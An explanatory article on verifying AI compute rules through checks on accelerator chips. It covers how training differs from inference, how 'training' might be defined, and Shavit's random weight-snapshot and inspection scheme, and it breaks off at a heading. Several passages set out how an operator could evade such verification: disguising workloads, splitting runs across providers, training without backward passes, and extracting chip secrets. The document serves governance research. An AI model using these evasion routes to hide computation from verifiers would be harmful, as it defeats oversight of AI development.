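# Detecting disallowed AI training and weight changes through checks on the chip

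## Training, inference and the parties to a check

On-chip verification is a family of proposed methods for checking compliance with rules on artificial intelligence (AI) using the chips that do the computing. These chips are accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100 and H200, which specialize in the matrix multiplications that neural networks rely on. Data centers house thousands of them. A neural network's behavior depends on stored numbers called weights, or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, and inference uses the finished model to produce answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting frontier AI development, notes in its *Summary* (2026) of verification methods that most chips that do one can also do the other. If states banned large training runs and a chip owner claimed to be doing only inference,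 other parties would need some way to check.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early detailed design. A chip's built-in software occasionally saves a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory, the developer keeps records that explain where those weights came from, and governments track chip sales so that nobody builds up a hidden stock. Shavit drew on nuclear inspection, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Other researchers have since looked for signs of training in a chip's sensor readings and power supply, and for ways to prove that a deployed model is the one a regulator approved. Much of this is still at the research stage. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today, but could after five years of serious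 effort.

### A training step and an inference request

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each step uses a batch of examples, which for a language model is a large number of tokens (words or pieces of words). A step has four phases.

In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the network layer by layer, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token. A loss function then measures how far those probabilities were from the text that actually followed. The chips keep each layer's intermediate results, called activations, because the next phase uses them.

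The backward pass runs from the loss back through the layers. It computes a gradient for every weight, a number measuring how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly.

The chips then have to exchange gradients and average them. A large run usually has many copies of the model, each processing a different part of the batch, so each copy has gradients only for its own part. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2-byte gradients, each copy contributes 140 gigabytes per step. In practice, the chips send much of this data while the backward pass is still running.

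Last, the optimizer update changes the weights. The common optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for every weight *w*, one of its gradient *g* and one of the gradient squared. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly in the early steps, the update is:

- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ are constants just below 1, η is the step size and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update does little arithmetic for the amount of data it moves in and out of memory. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore expect memory bandwidth to limit the update's speed. They measured the current that an H200 draws during training and inference, and they note that inference has neither a backward pass nor an optimizer update.

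An inference request has two phases. The chips first process the prompt's tokens in parallel, in one forward pass or a few large ones, and store some results for each token in the key-value cache. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another forward pass that uses the cache. The weights do not change in either phase.

Generation is slow for the amount of arithmetic involved, because the chip must read all the weights from memory for each new token. An H200 can read about 4.8 terabytes per second, so reading 140 gigabytes of weights takes about 29 milliseconds. Servers process many users' requests together so that they can use each reading of the weights for all of them.

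### Operations and memory

A forward pass costs about 2 operations per parameter per token, since each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, a ratio that Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat as a physical constraint on anyone who tries to hide training. It has two products to compute for each weight: one yields the weight's own gradient, the other carries the error signal back to the layer below. Training therefore costs about 6 operations per parameter per token:

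training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and inference takes about two. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 4.2 × 10²³ operations. This rule leaves out some of the computation that long contexts require. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of the network, it counts only the parameters that the token passes through. A count of operations alone cannot distinguish training from inference, because the same model could run inference on three trillion tokens with the same number of operations.

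Training and inference differ more sharply in memory use. Ordinary mixed-precision training does most of its arithmetic on 2-byte numbers but keeps a 4-byte master copy of each weight so that rounding does not erase very small updates. The Adam optimizer also stores two averages per weight, at 4 bytes each.

| Held in memory | Bytes per parameter | Model with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
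| Weights, 2-byte copy (the only row that inference needs) | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
| Weights, 4-byte master copy | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's average of the gradient | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total for training, before activations | 16 | 1,120 GB |

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone would just about fit on one such chip, while the training state would fill eight and leave almost no room for activations. Both figures assume ordinary practice and can vary. Operators often store each weight in 1 byte or less for inference, and optimizers that use less memory shrink the training total. The key-value cache increases the memory that inference needs. In Meta's Llama 3 70B it takes about a third of a megabyte per token, so a few long conversations can occupy tens of gigabytes. Because inference can also fill a chip's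 memory, full memory is only a hint of training.

### Fine-tuning and the vocabulary of hardware security

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than the original run, to change its behavior or improve its performance on a task. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and needs the amount of memory shown in the table.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the base weights fixed and training small added matrices, called an adapter. For a d × k weight matrix W, LoRA adds the product of a d × r matrix and an r × k matrix, with r much smaller than d or k. If d = k = 8,192 and r = 16, the added matrices hold 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% of the 67 million in W. Gradients and optimizer state shrink in proportion. People disagree over whether a model with an adapter still counts as the same model.

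Accelerators keep weights in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that send it data much faster than ordinary computer memory can. Firmware is the software that starts the device and controls its basic functions. It runs on the device itself, beneath the operating system and the user's programs.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any input, including a 140-gigabyte file of weights, into 256 bits. Changing one weight produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A verifier can therefore keep only a model's hash and use it later to check whether a file is the same model file.

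Attestation is a statement, signed with a key held in hardware, about which firmware, software or data a chip has loaded. Typically the chip hashes what it loads and signs the hash, and the verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. The root of trust is the component that the other checks rely on and that no lower-level component checks. It is often a small amount of unchangeable code together with a secret key. In secure boot, for example, the root of trust checks the firmware's signature before letting it run. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements, so attestation is only as reliable as the chip's resistance to tampering.

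Governance researchers use the term hardware-enabled mechanism for a function in AI hardware that serves a policy goal. It doesn't always require a new chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that changes to firmware or drivers may be enough where they can build on secure boot or trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that shield code and data from the rest of the system.

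### Provers and verifiers

In Shavit's terms, the Prover runs the chips and must show compliance, and the Verifier checks it. He assumes that the Prover may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Detection methods therefore target secret violations, while open ones call for sanctions or other enforcement. The difficulty of detection depends on what the Prover controls.

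A cloud tenant rents chips from a provider, which can act as the verifier or report to one. Rahman and Tajdari describe a tenant that controls its own programs but not the host operating system, the hardware, or the hypervisor that divides the machine among customers. The tenant can make its workload look like something else, but the provider takes the readings. The tenant can also split a run among several providers so that each sees only a small job, and catching this requires every provider to be able to recognize training on its own machines.

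An operator that owns the hardware controls the full software stack, so it could disguise the workload and falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results apply to such an operator only if the hardware prevents it from switching off or altering the chip's counters, or sending invented readings to the monitor. They assume that the hardware does this.

A state may own the data centers or back the company that does, and it can draw on intelligence services, laboratories and time. Shavit wants a system that withstands government hackers and attacks on the chip supply chain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, take an agreement between the United States and China as their model case. They think existing AI chips may not be secure enough for this setting, and suggest that physical access by inspectors can often make up for missing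 technology. Each state would be both prover and verifier, and each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Even a state that is complying with the agreement would therefore find it hard to provide evidence that exposes its weights, training data or military uses of AI.

### Three rules to check

A **compute cap** forbids training runs above a stated number of operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets the cap at 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring from 10²² upward. By the rule of thumb above, a model with 70 billion parameters would reach the cap after 2.4 trillion tokens. The limit is strict, because the draft estimates that training the openly available DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft also prohibits holding more than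 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At 40% of their nominal 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

A reading from one chip is not enough to check a cap, because the capped quantity is a sum over many chips and weeks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that seven would send inspectors to the site and four include verification mechanisms on the chip.

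An **inference-only rule** lets a facility run models but not train them. Scher and colleagues' monitoring begins with this distinction. *Article VII*, a draft treaty text on chip use from If Anyone Builds It, would allow limits on the links between chips to help tell permitted inference from prohibited training. If the inspecting body could not get enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off. A working paper by more than two dozen researchers, from early October 2026, went further. It proposed a halt of perhaps ten years in the production of chips that can train frontier models, with inference-only chips made instead. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal in Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

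A **model freeze** forbids changes to a model after its approval. It matters because an evaluation is weak evidence of safety if the operator can evaluate one set of weights and deploy another. To establish authenticity, Scher and Thiergart would show that the evaluated and deployed code and weights are the same. Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification prototypes, gives a similar example in its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the claim that the model on a given set of chips is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations. The October working paper includes a physical version of the freeze, in which some inference-only chips would carry an approved model's weights in their circuits, as members of the group wrote in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

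### The law in late 2026

No law in force at the start of December 2026 appears to require any of these checks on the chip. The nearest American precedent, Executive Order 14110, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It was issued in October 2023 and rescinded in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but it relies on the developer to notify the authorities.

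Lawmakers in Washington have concentrated on where chips are. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders had cleared the act for the annual defense bill by early December, but Congress had not yet passed that bill. The committee text of March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows the mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic audit. The mechanism is meant to show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, and a chip can pass that test regardless of what it is used to train. Eastland also describes a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 on who gets access to clusters, which takes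 a first step toward keeping Chinese firms off those that could train advanced models.

Even less exists between governments. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to keep talking and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to extend to comprehensive AI governance. Verification between the two countries is still a research topic. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), for example, examines what past cooperation suggests about the possibilities and limits of such verification.

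## What counts as training and what counts as a changed model

A rule against training needs a definition of training that a verifier can check on a chip. An ordinary pretraining run counts as training under almost any definition, because it computes gradients, changes the weights and uses an enormous amount of computation. Other practices do only one or two of these things, so whether they count depends on the definition.

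### Three definitions

Training can be defined by the operations a chip runs, namely a backward pass followed by an optimizer update. Applying this definition requires the chip, or an instrument beside it, to detect those phases, either from the code or from traces such as memory use and power draw. A few seconds of observation might be enough, and the check doesn't require knowing which model is in memory.

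If training is defined by its result, it has taken place when a model's stored parameters have changed and the change persists. To detect this, the chip has to record the weights, or a hash of them, at two moments. It also has to identify which part of its memory holds weights, since the key-value cache changes with every token even without training. Someone also has to find out what happened to the changed copy, because a change that vanishes when a request ends doesn't meet this definition.

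Training can be defined as using more than a threshold amount of computation to improve a model. A chip can count its own operations, but the count doesn't show which of them were used to improve a model, and it doesn't include operations that other chips performed in earlier months. That information has to come from the developer's records.

Existing law mostly goes by the amount of computation used in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that computation combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. As a rule, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. It calls computation an "imperfect proxy". For example,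 a model that only transcribes speech would not be general-purpose even at 10²⁴ operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

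### Reinforcement learning

Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a batch of tasks, usually several times each, and a checker or another model gives each attempt a reward. An optimizer update makes the better attempts more likely, and the updated model produces the next batch. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, weights an attempt with reward r by (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the same task.

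Generating the attempts takes most of the time in each step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. Its own runs, some with shorter answers, gave 49% and 58%. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 tokens or more.

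Generation can account for a much smaller share of operations than of time, because it runs slowly for the amount of arithmetic it involves. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations if the developer trains once on every token. The share rises if the developer discards attempts. For instance, when all attempts at a task earn the same reward, GRPO gives them zero weight and the model learns nothing from them. If the developer trains on one token in four, generation's share is 57%.

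Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage repeatedly instead of adding one token at a time, need far more operations to generate text. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), quadrupling the sampling in the update phase raised total operations by only about 47%. If the operations in that phase grew in proportion to the sampling, generation accounted for roughly 84% of the total before the increase.

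In reinforcement learning, generating attempts and updating weights can run on different chips. Gholipour and colleagues point out that the attempts come from the same inference engines that companies use to serve customers. Under a definition based on operations, a chip that only generates is doing inference, even in the middle of a training run, because it never runs a backward pass. Under a definition based on results, it differs from a chip serving the public because it keeps receiving new weights from the chips that do the updating, while a serving chip would normally keep the same weights for much longer. Under a definition based on amount, the answer depends on whether the rule counts generation. A rule could also treat reinforcement learning separately, since Shavit expects that monitoring could reveal what fraction of a run's steps used it.

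### Training with forward passes only

Zeroth-order methods train a model without a backward pass. They measure the loss at different settings of the weights and never compute its gradient exactly. The best known for language models is MeZO, from 2023, which Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GRZO*, take as their starting point. MeZO picks a random direction ξ in the space of all the weights and measures the loss L twice, with the weights w shifted slightly each way:

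- ℓ₊ = L(w + μξ)
- ℓ₋ = L(w − μξ)
- w ← w − α · (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋) / (2μ) · ξ

Here μ is the size of the shift and α is the step size. The weights move toward whichever side had the lower loss. ξ contains as many numbers as the model does, but the chip can regenerate it from a random seed instead of storing it. The chip also doesn't have to store activations for a backward pass. *AGZO* (2026) puts MeZO's memory use at roughly a quarter of what ordinary fine-tuning needs. Each step takes two forward passes, or about 4 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for ordinary training. But one random direction among billions gives a very noisy estimate of the gradient, so learning is slow.

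GRZO reduces the noise by giving each example in the batch a different direction, and it still uses two forward passes per step. On one task, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B with GRZO took 17.82 gigabytes of memory, 0.5% more than inference alone. GRZO averaged 78.6 over nine tasks, compared with 75.6 for MeZO. *StructZO* (October 2026) reports that its results on OPT and Llama 3.1 models are close to those of Adam with a backward pass.

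Evolution strategies apply the same idea to a larger set of shifted copies. Each copy attempts some tasks, and the model's parameters then move by an average of the shifts, weighted by reward. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) needed only 30 copies per step to fine-tune all the parameters of models with up to 8 billion. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, they raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 8.1% to 61.2%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 51.3%. They tuned the reinforcement learning settings for each model but kept the evolution strategies settings fixed, so the comparison doesn't seem to favor evolution strategies. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that evolution strategies generally beat reinforcement learning on mathematics problems when the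 models had more than about two attempts at each.

Pretraining without a backward pass is much harder than fine-tuning without one. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that runs at up to 91% of the speed of pure inference, and used it to train a very small language model from scratch. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a transformer of similar dimensions trained with backward passes. But the largest run took around 180 times as many chip-hours as the transformer, which was trained with plain gradient descent rather than a stronger optimizer such as Adam. Results were significantly worse with only two shifted copies per step, as in MeZO. On this evidence, forward-only pretraining at the frontier would take a prohibitive amount of compute, although forward-only fine-tuning already works.

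None of this counts as training if training is defined by the operations performed, because there is no backward pass. The other two definitions do cover it, but a verifier would have to replace the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token with one for the method used.

### Weights that change during use

In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights while it is in use. For example, it might take a few gradient steps on a long document before answering questions about it. This counts as training under a rule based on the operation performed. Under a rule based on the result, it depends on whether the system keeps the new weights. The stored model is unchanged if the system discards them after the answer, but moves a little further from the approved version with each use if it keeps them. A rule based on the amount of training would have to specify whether to add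 up requests, since each one adds almost nothing but a popular service handles millions.

Rahman and Tajdari included online learning disguised as inference among their test workloads and labeled it as training. That is reasonable for a detector, but an inference-only rule with the same definition would also forbid a service that adapts a model to one document and then discards the changes.

### Averaging, quantizing and pruning

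A developer can make a new model by averaging the weights of two existing ones, which works mainly when both come from the same base model. Each new weight is (w₁ + w₂)/2. This takes 2 operations per parameter, about as many as a forward pass on a single token, and an ordinary processor can do it without an accelerator. Judged by the type and amount of computation, almost nothing has happened, but the merged model may combine abilities that nobody has evaluated together.

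Quantizing rounds each weight so that it fits in fewer bits. Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant or sets them to zero. Neither needs a gradient, but developers often retrain a model after pruning it, and that retraining counts as training.

Quantization can change a model's abilities as well as compress it, so an evaluation of the original can be a poor guide to the quantized copy. Good methods usually reduce quality only a little. But when Sarkar and colleagues used a simple method to round the weights of RWKV-7, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to 1 byte each, the model could at first solve no problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Forward-only training then restored part of this ability. This evidence comes from one model and a crude method.

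European regulators include the original model's computation when they classify a quantized model or a distilled one (a model that learned from a larger model's outputs), according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For other modifications, a company that changes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. That threshold would be useless for a model freeze, because most fine-tuning uses far less. A California bill summarized by the California State Assembly defined "post-training modification" much more broadly, to include giving a model access to tools or data, which no check on the weights would reveal.

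### Data from another site

Suppose a model at one site generates a trillion tokens and a second site trains a new model on them. The first site runs only inference, so its model's weights never change. If both models have 70 billion parameters, generating the tokens takes 1.4 × 10²³ operations and training on them takes 4.2 × 10²³. If the generating model is ten times larger, generation takes 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times as many as training.

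PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European guidelines count the generation of synthetic data as part of training computation. A chip generating text can't apply that rule by itself, because it can't detect whether the text will go to a customer or into a training set, and the operator may not have decided yet.

The table below gives the answer for each case. Under "amount", a yes means that the computation counts toward the threshold.

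| Case | Operation | Result | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, chips that update the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, chips that only generate attempts | No | Yes, when new weights arrive | If the rule includes generation |
| Zeroth-order methods and evolution strategies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test-time training, new weights discarded | Yes | No | If the rule adds up requests |
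| Test-time training, new weights kept | Yes | Yes | If the rule adds up requests |
| Averaging two models | No | Yes | Negligible, unless the originals' computation counts |
| Quantizing or pruning without retraining | No | Yes | Negligible, unless the original's computation counts |
| Generating data for training at another site | No | No | If the rule includes synthetic data |

### Does the backward pass give training away?

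Some of the optimism about detecting training rests on a physical argument. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Training requires a backward pass.
2. Because of the backward pass, training takes about three times as many operations as inference on the same tokens.
3. Those operations use energy, and the operator can't prevent them from leaving a trace that the verifier can read.
4. No permitted workload leaves the same trace.

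Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can shift energy use around or train less, but can't reduce training's energy use to that of inference without giving up the weight update. This is a more careful version of the argument that nobody can train on a monitored chip without the verifier noticing. Some of their disguised runs escaped detection even with trustworthy readings.

Premise 2 is sound for ordinary training, and whether premise 3 holds depends on the instruments. Premise 4 is doubtful if the trace records only energy use, because the threefold difference is per token and the verifier may not know how many tokens a chip has processed. Test-time training adds to the doubt, because a rule that permits it also permits some backward passes.

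Premise 1 is false as stated, because zeroth-order methods and evolution strategies train models without a backward pass. Averaging, quantizing and pruning also produce new weights without one, though they hardly count as training. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data are compatible with the premise, but the backward pass may happen on a chip that the verifier isn't monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari sort their evasion strategies into six classes, none of which is forward-only training, so their detection rates don't cover it.

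It is easier to defend the weaker premise that pretraining a large model at a tolerable cost requires a backward pass. The 180-fold cost of EGGROLL's largest run supports this premise, at least for now. An argument built on it is useful against large secret runs but of little use against fine-tuning.

### A definition for each rule

A compute cap needs the definition based on the amount of computation. The total should include the computation used to generate reinforcement learning attempts and synthetic data, to run forward-only training, and to make any earlier models that the new model is built from. Otherwise a developer could stay under the cap by dividing the work into stages.

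The definition by operation best suits an inference-only rule, because the verifier has to judge a facility while it is running, possibly before anyone has saved a new model. But the rule should forbid any computed change to the weights and treat the backward pass as evidence of one. The drafters would have to explicitly permit or forbid test-time training. Even then, the facility could generate data or attempts for training elsewhere, and only a cap on the total would cover that.

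A model freeze needs to define a change by its result, so the verifier checks whether the stored weights are identical to the approved ones, regardless of how they might have changed. Under this strict definition, a quantized copy needs its own approval. This burdens operators but is reasonable given what happened to RWKV-7. The freeze also has to cover adapters, prompts and steering, since they can change a model's behavior without changing the base weights.

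## Weight snapshots recorded by the chip

Shavit's design uses a model's weights as evidence of its training history. Each optimizer update changes the weights, so the weight shard (the part of the weights held in one chip's memory) is a nearly unique product of all the training up to that moment. An inspector with a record of the shard can ask the developer what training produced it.

### From the interrupt to the inspection

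The procedure runs as follows:

1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip's work and briefly freezes it.
2. The chip sends a copy of its weight shard to the host, the ordinary processor that manages it. The host saves the copy in storage that the prover controls.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the same part of memory, using the accelerator's own processing power.
4. The firmware either keeps the hash on the chip, in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it uses a server, the chip resumes work only after the server confirms receipt.
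5. The prover reports the hashes to the verifier, along with hashed training transcripts that account for them.
6. The verifier picks some chips at random and inspects them, to check that the prover has reported their logs honestly.

Snapshots have to be taken at random times because a prover who knew the schedule could put fake weights in memory just before each one. Shavit gives every clock cycle the same chance of triggering a snapshot, so the time since the last snapshot doesn't help the prover predict the next one. For an average of one snapshot every ten days on a 1.8 gigahertz chip, the chance per cycle is about one in 1.6 quadrillion.

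The hash lets the prover keep the weights secret, because nobody can reconstruct billions of weights from 256 bits. However, a verifier that has a public model's weights could hash them in the same arrangement and recognize the model on a chip. The hash also commits the prover to one particular shard. The prover has to keep a copy of that shard until the verifier no longer needs it, because re-running the training gives only approximately the same weights, which would not match the hash.

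An inspector can visit the data center, or the prover can remove the server's storage drives and send the server to a neutral site. The inspector first compares the chip's serial number with the one the verifier asked for, to confirm that the prover still owns the chip. The inspector then reads the hashes and looks for physical signs of tampering. Shavit thinks remote reports may be enough to deter most provers, but wants inspections for provers with the skill and resources to attack the chip itself.

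The design also requires chips to refuse unsigned firmware and chipmakers to sign only firmware that logs snapshots. Chips would have to reject older signed versions without snapshot logging. They would also have to attest to the update well before an inspection, or a prover could install the logging firmware at the last minute. NVIDIA has used a similar firmware mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. If a chip lacks the necessary security hardware, Shavit suggests permanently pairing it with a host processor that has it.

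### How many chips to inspect

One incriminating chip from each forbidden run is enough. To catch a run with probability p, the verifier must inspect s chips in each monitoring period, where:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · Tm/T

- H is the size of the run in operations.
- a is the number of operations that one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
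- C is the number of chips that the prover owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- Tm is the monitoring period in days, and the verifier should catch the run within this time after it ends.

The formula for s follows from q, the chance that a single inspection succeeds. A run of H operations in T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip is part of the run with probability H/(aTC). A chip logs at least one snapshot in Tm days with probability 1 − e^(−f·Tm). The product of these two probabilities is q. The verifier makes s · T/Tm inspections during the run, and they all fail with probability (1 − q)^(s·T/Tm). Requiring this to be at most 1 − p and solving for s gives the formula.

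Suppose a prover with 100,000 H100s does a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, with f = 0.1 and p = 0.9. Shavit puts an H100 at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day, so the run takes about 114,600 chip-days. Spread over 365 days, it uses 314 chips, or 0.314% of the stock. With a monitoring period of 30 days, a chip has a 95% chance of logging a snapshot, so q is about 0.298%. The first factor in the formula is then 771, and multiplying it by 30/365 gives about 63 inspections per monitoring period, or 771 over a year.

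This is the number in Shavit's table of results, but the caption gives only "T=30 days". Those 30 days must be the monitoring period, Tm, because the answer would be 758 if the run length were also 30 days. The table also lists how many H100s would complete each run in one year, which fits a run length of T = 365 days.

The two answers are close because the length of the run hardly matters. When the run occupies a small share of the stock, the formula reduces to a simple rule:

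inspections per year ≈ 2.42 × the number of such runs that the whole stock could complete in a year

The factor 2.42 is −ln(0.1)/0.95. In a year, 100,000 H100s could complete about 318 runs of this size. If a prover uses fewer chips for longer, each inspection is less likely to detect the run, but the prover faces more inspections. Shavit calculates that stretching a run up to 100 times longer lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time raises the probability.

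| Training run | Operations | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections per year, 100,000 chips | Inspections per year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 19 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected, 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
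| Projected, 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | Stock too small | 58 |

These numbers suit a verifier who cares about the largest runs. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would require inspecting almost a quarter of the 100,000 chips every year.

The 90% figure applies only to runs that reach at least 2H. A snapshot from before a run passes H proves nothing, because the prover could have stopped there, so only snapshots from the second half of a 2H run count. Shavit points out that the verifier can compensate by halving H in the formula, which in the example takes about 1,540 inspections a year. But some of the snapshots would then come from runs between half the limit and the limit, so the rule would have to require developers to declare those runs too.

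The formula also assumes that the run uses every chip at full nominal speed. Real runs are slower, so they occupy more chips. At 40% of nominal speed, about 308 inspections a year would be enough, instead of 771. Faster chips increase the number of inspections needed, as do better algorithms, which reach the same capability with fewer operations.

### The cost of pausing

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can send about 64 gigabytes per second to its host, so copying the whole memory takes at least 1.25 seconds. That delay is trivial for one chip, but large training runs are synchronized, so when one chip stops, the others soon have to wait for its gradients. With f = 0.1, a cluster of 10,000 chips takes 1,000 snapshots a day. If each snapshot halts the whole cluster, the cluster loses 1,250 seconds, about 1.4% of the day. A cluster of 100,000 chips loses about 14%. Shavit remarks that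 developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, and the larger cluster's overhead is closer to 20%.

Taking fewer snapshots reduces the loss but requires more inspections. The table applies the formula to the same 9.9 × 10²⁴ run and stock of 100,000 chips. The last column assumes the prover uses all the chips in one synchronized cluster for its permitted work.

| Average time between snapshots | Chance of a snapshot in 30 days | Inspections per year | Time lost |
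|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 95% | 771 | 14% |
| 20 days | 78% | 943 | 7% |
| 50 days | 45% | 1,625 | 3% |

The inspection numbers in the lower rows are too high for a year-long run. The formula applies the first month's chance of finding a hash to the whole run, but hashes stay on the chip, so later inspections are more likely to find one. Taking fewer snapshots looks worthwhile if inspections are cheap.

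Copying only the weights would also shorten the pause, because in ordinary mixed-precision training they take up 2 of the 16 bytes stored for each parameter. Even if the training state fills the chip's memory, the weights take up 10 gigabytes, which the link can carry in 0.16 seconds. The loss falls to about 0.2% for 10,000 chips and 1.8% for 100,000. The firmware could also copy the weights to a reserved part of the chip's own memory, which is dozens of times faster than the link, and send them to the host after work resumes. The pause would then last milliseconds, but the reserved space would take up an eighth of the memory, and the firmware would have to protect it from the prover's programs.

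The chip could save much more by recording only a compressed fingerprint of the weights. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) multiply each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix with orthonormal columns (perpendicular and of length one), then hash the resulting sketch. They prove that a change to the weights must either alter the sketch or affect many weights at once, in which case occasional re-running of steps is likely to catch it. Their system computes a sketch at every update. On a model with 2 billion parameters, all the record-keeping, including the sketches, increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Computing a sketch once every ten days would add far less overhead. But it couldn't simply replace Shavit's copy, because an inspector needs the actual shard to compare with an approximate re-run.

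Coordinating the snapshots would almost eliminate the pauses. If all the chips took a snapshot at the same moment, each over its own link, the cluster would stop for 1.25 seconds every ten days. However, the chips would all miss the same periods. Independent snapshots leave about 5% of chips with nothing logged in a given month, whereas coordinated snapshots carry a 5% chance that no chip logs anything. A run that fits into a month with no logs would go undetected however many chips the verifier inspects. Taking one snapshot a day would make such a gap extremely unlikely and still take only about 0.001% of the time.

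The remaining problem is how to trigger snapshots on all the chips without warning the prover. Shavit considers a central server that the verifier trusts, but notes that the prover might delay the server's signal long enough to swap the weights. The chips could instead calculate when to take snapshots from a shared secret, without a signal, but anyone who extracted the secret from one chip would know the schedule for all of them.

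Storage adds to the cost, mostly because of the copies. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so a chip's hashes for a year fit in little more than a kilobyte. At 80 gigabytes per copy, 100,000 chips produce about 290 petabytes a year, or 24 petabytes a month if the prover may delete the copies after each monitoring period. Saving only 10 gigabytes of weights per copy would cut this to 3 petabytes a month.

### Finding the weights in memory
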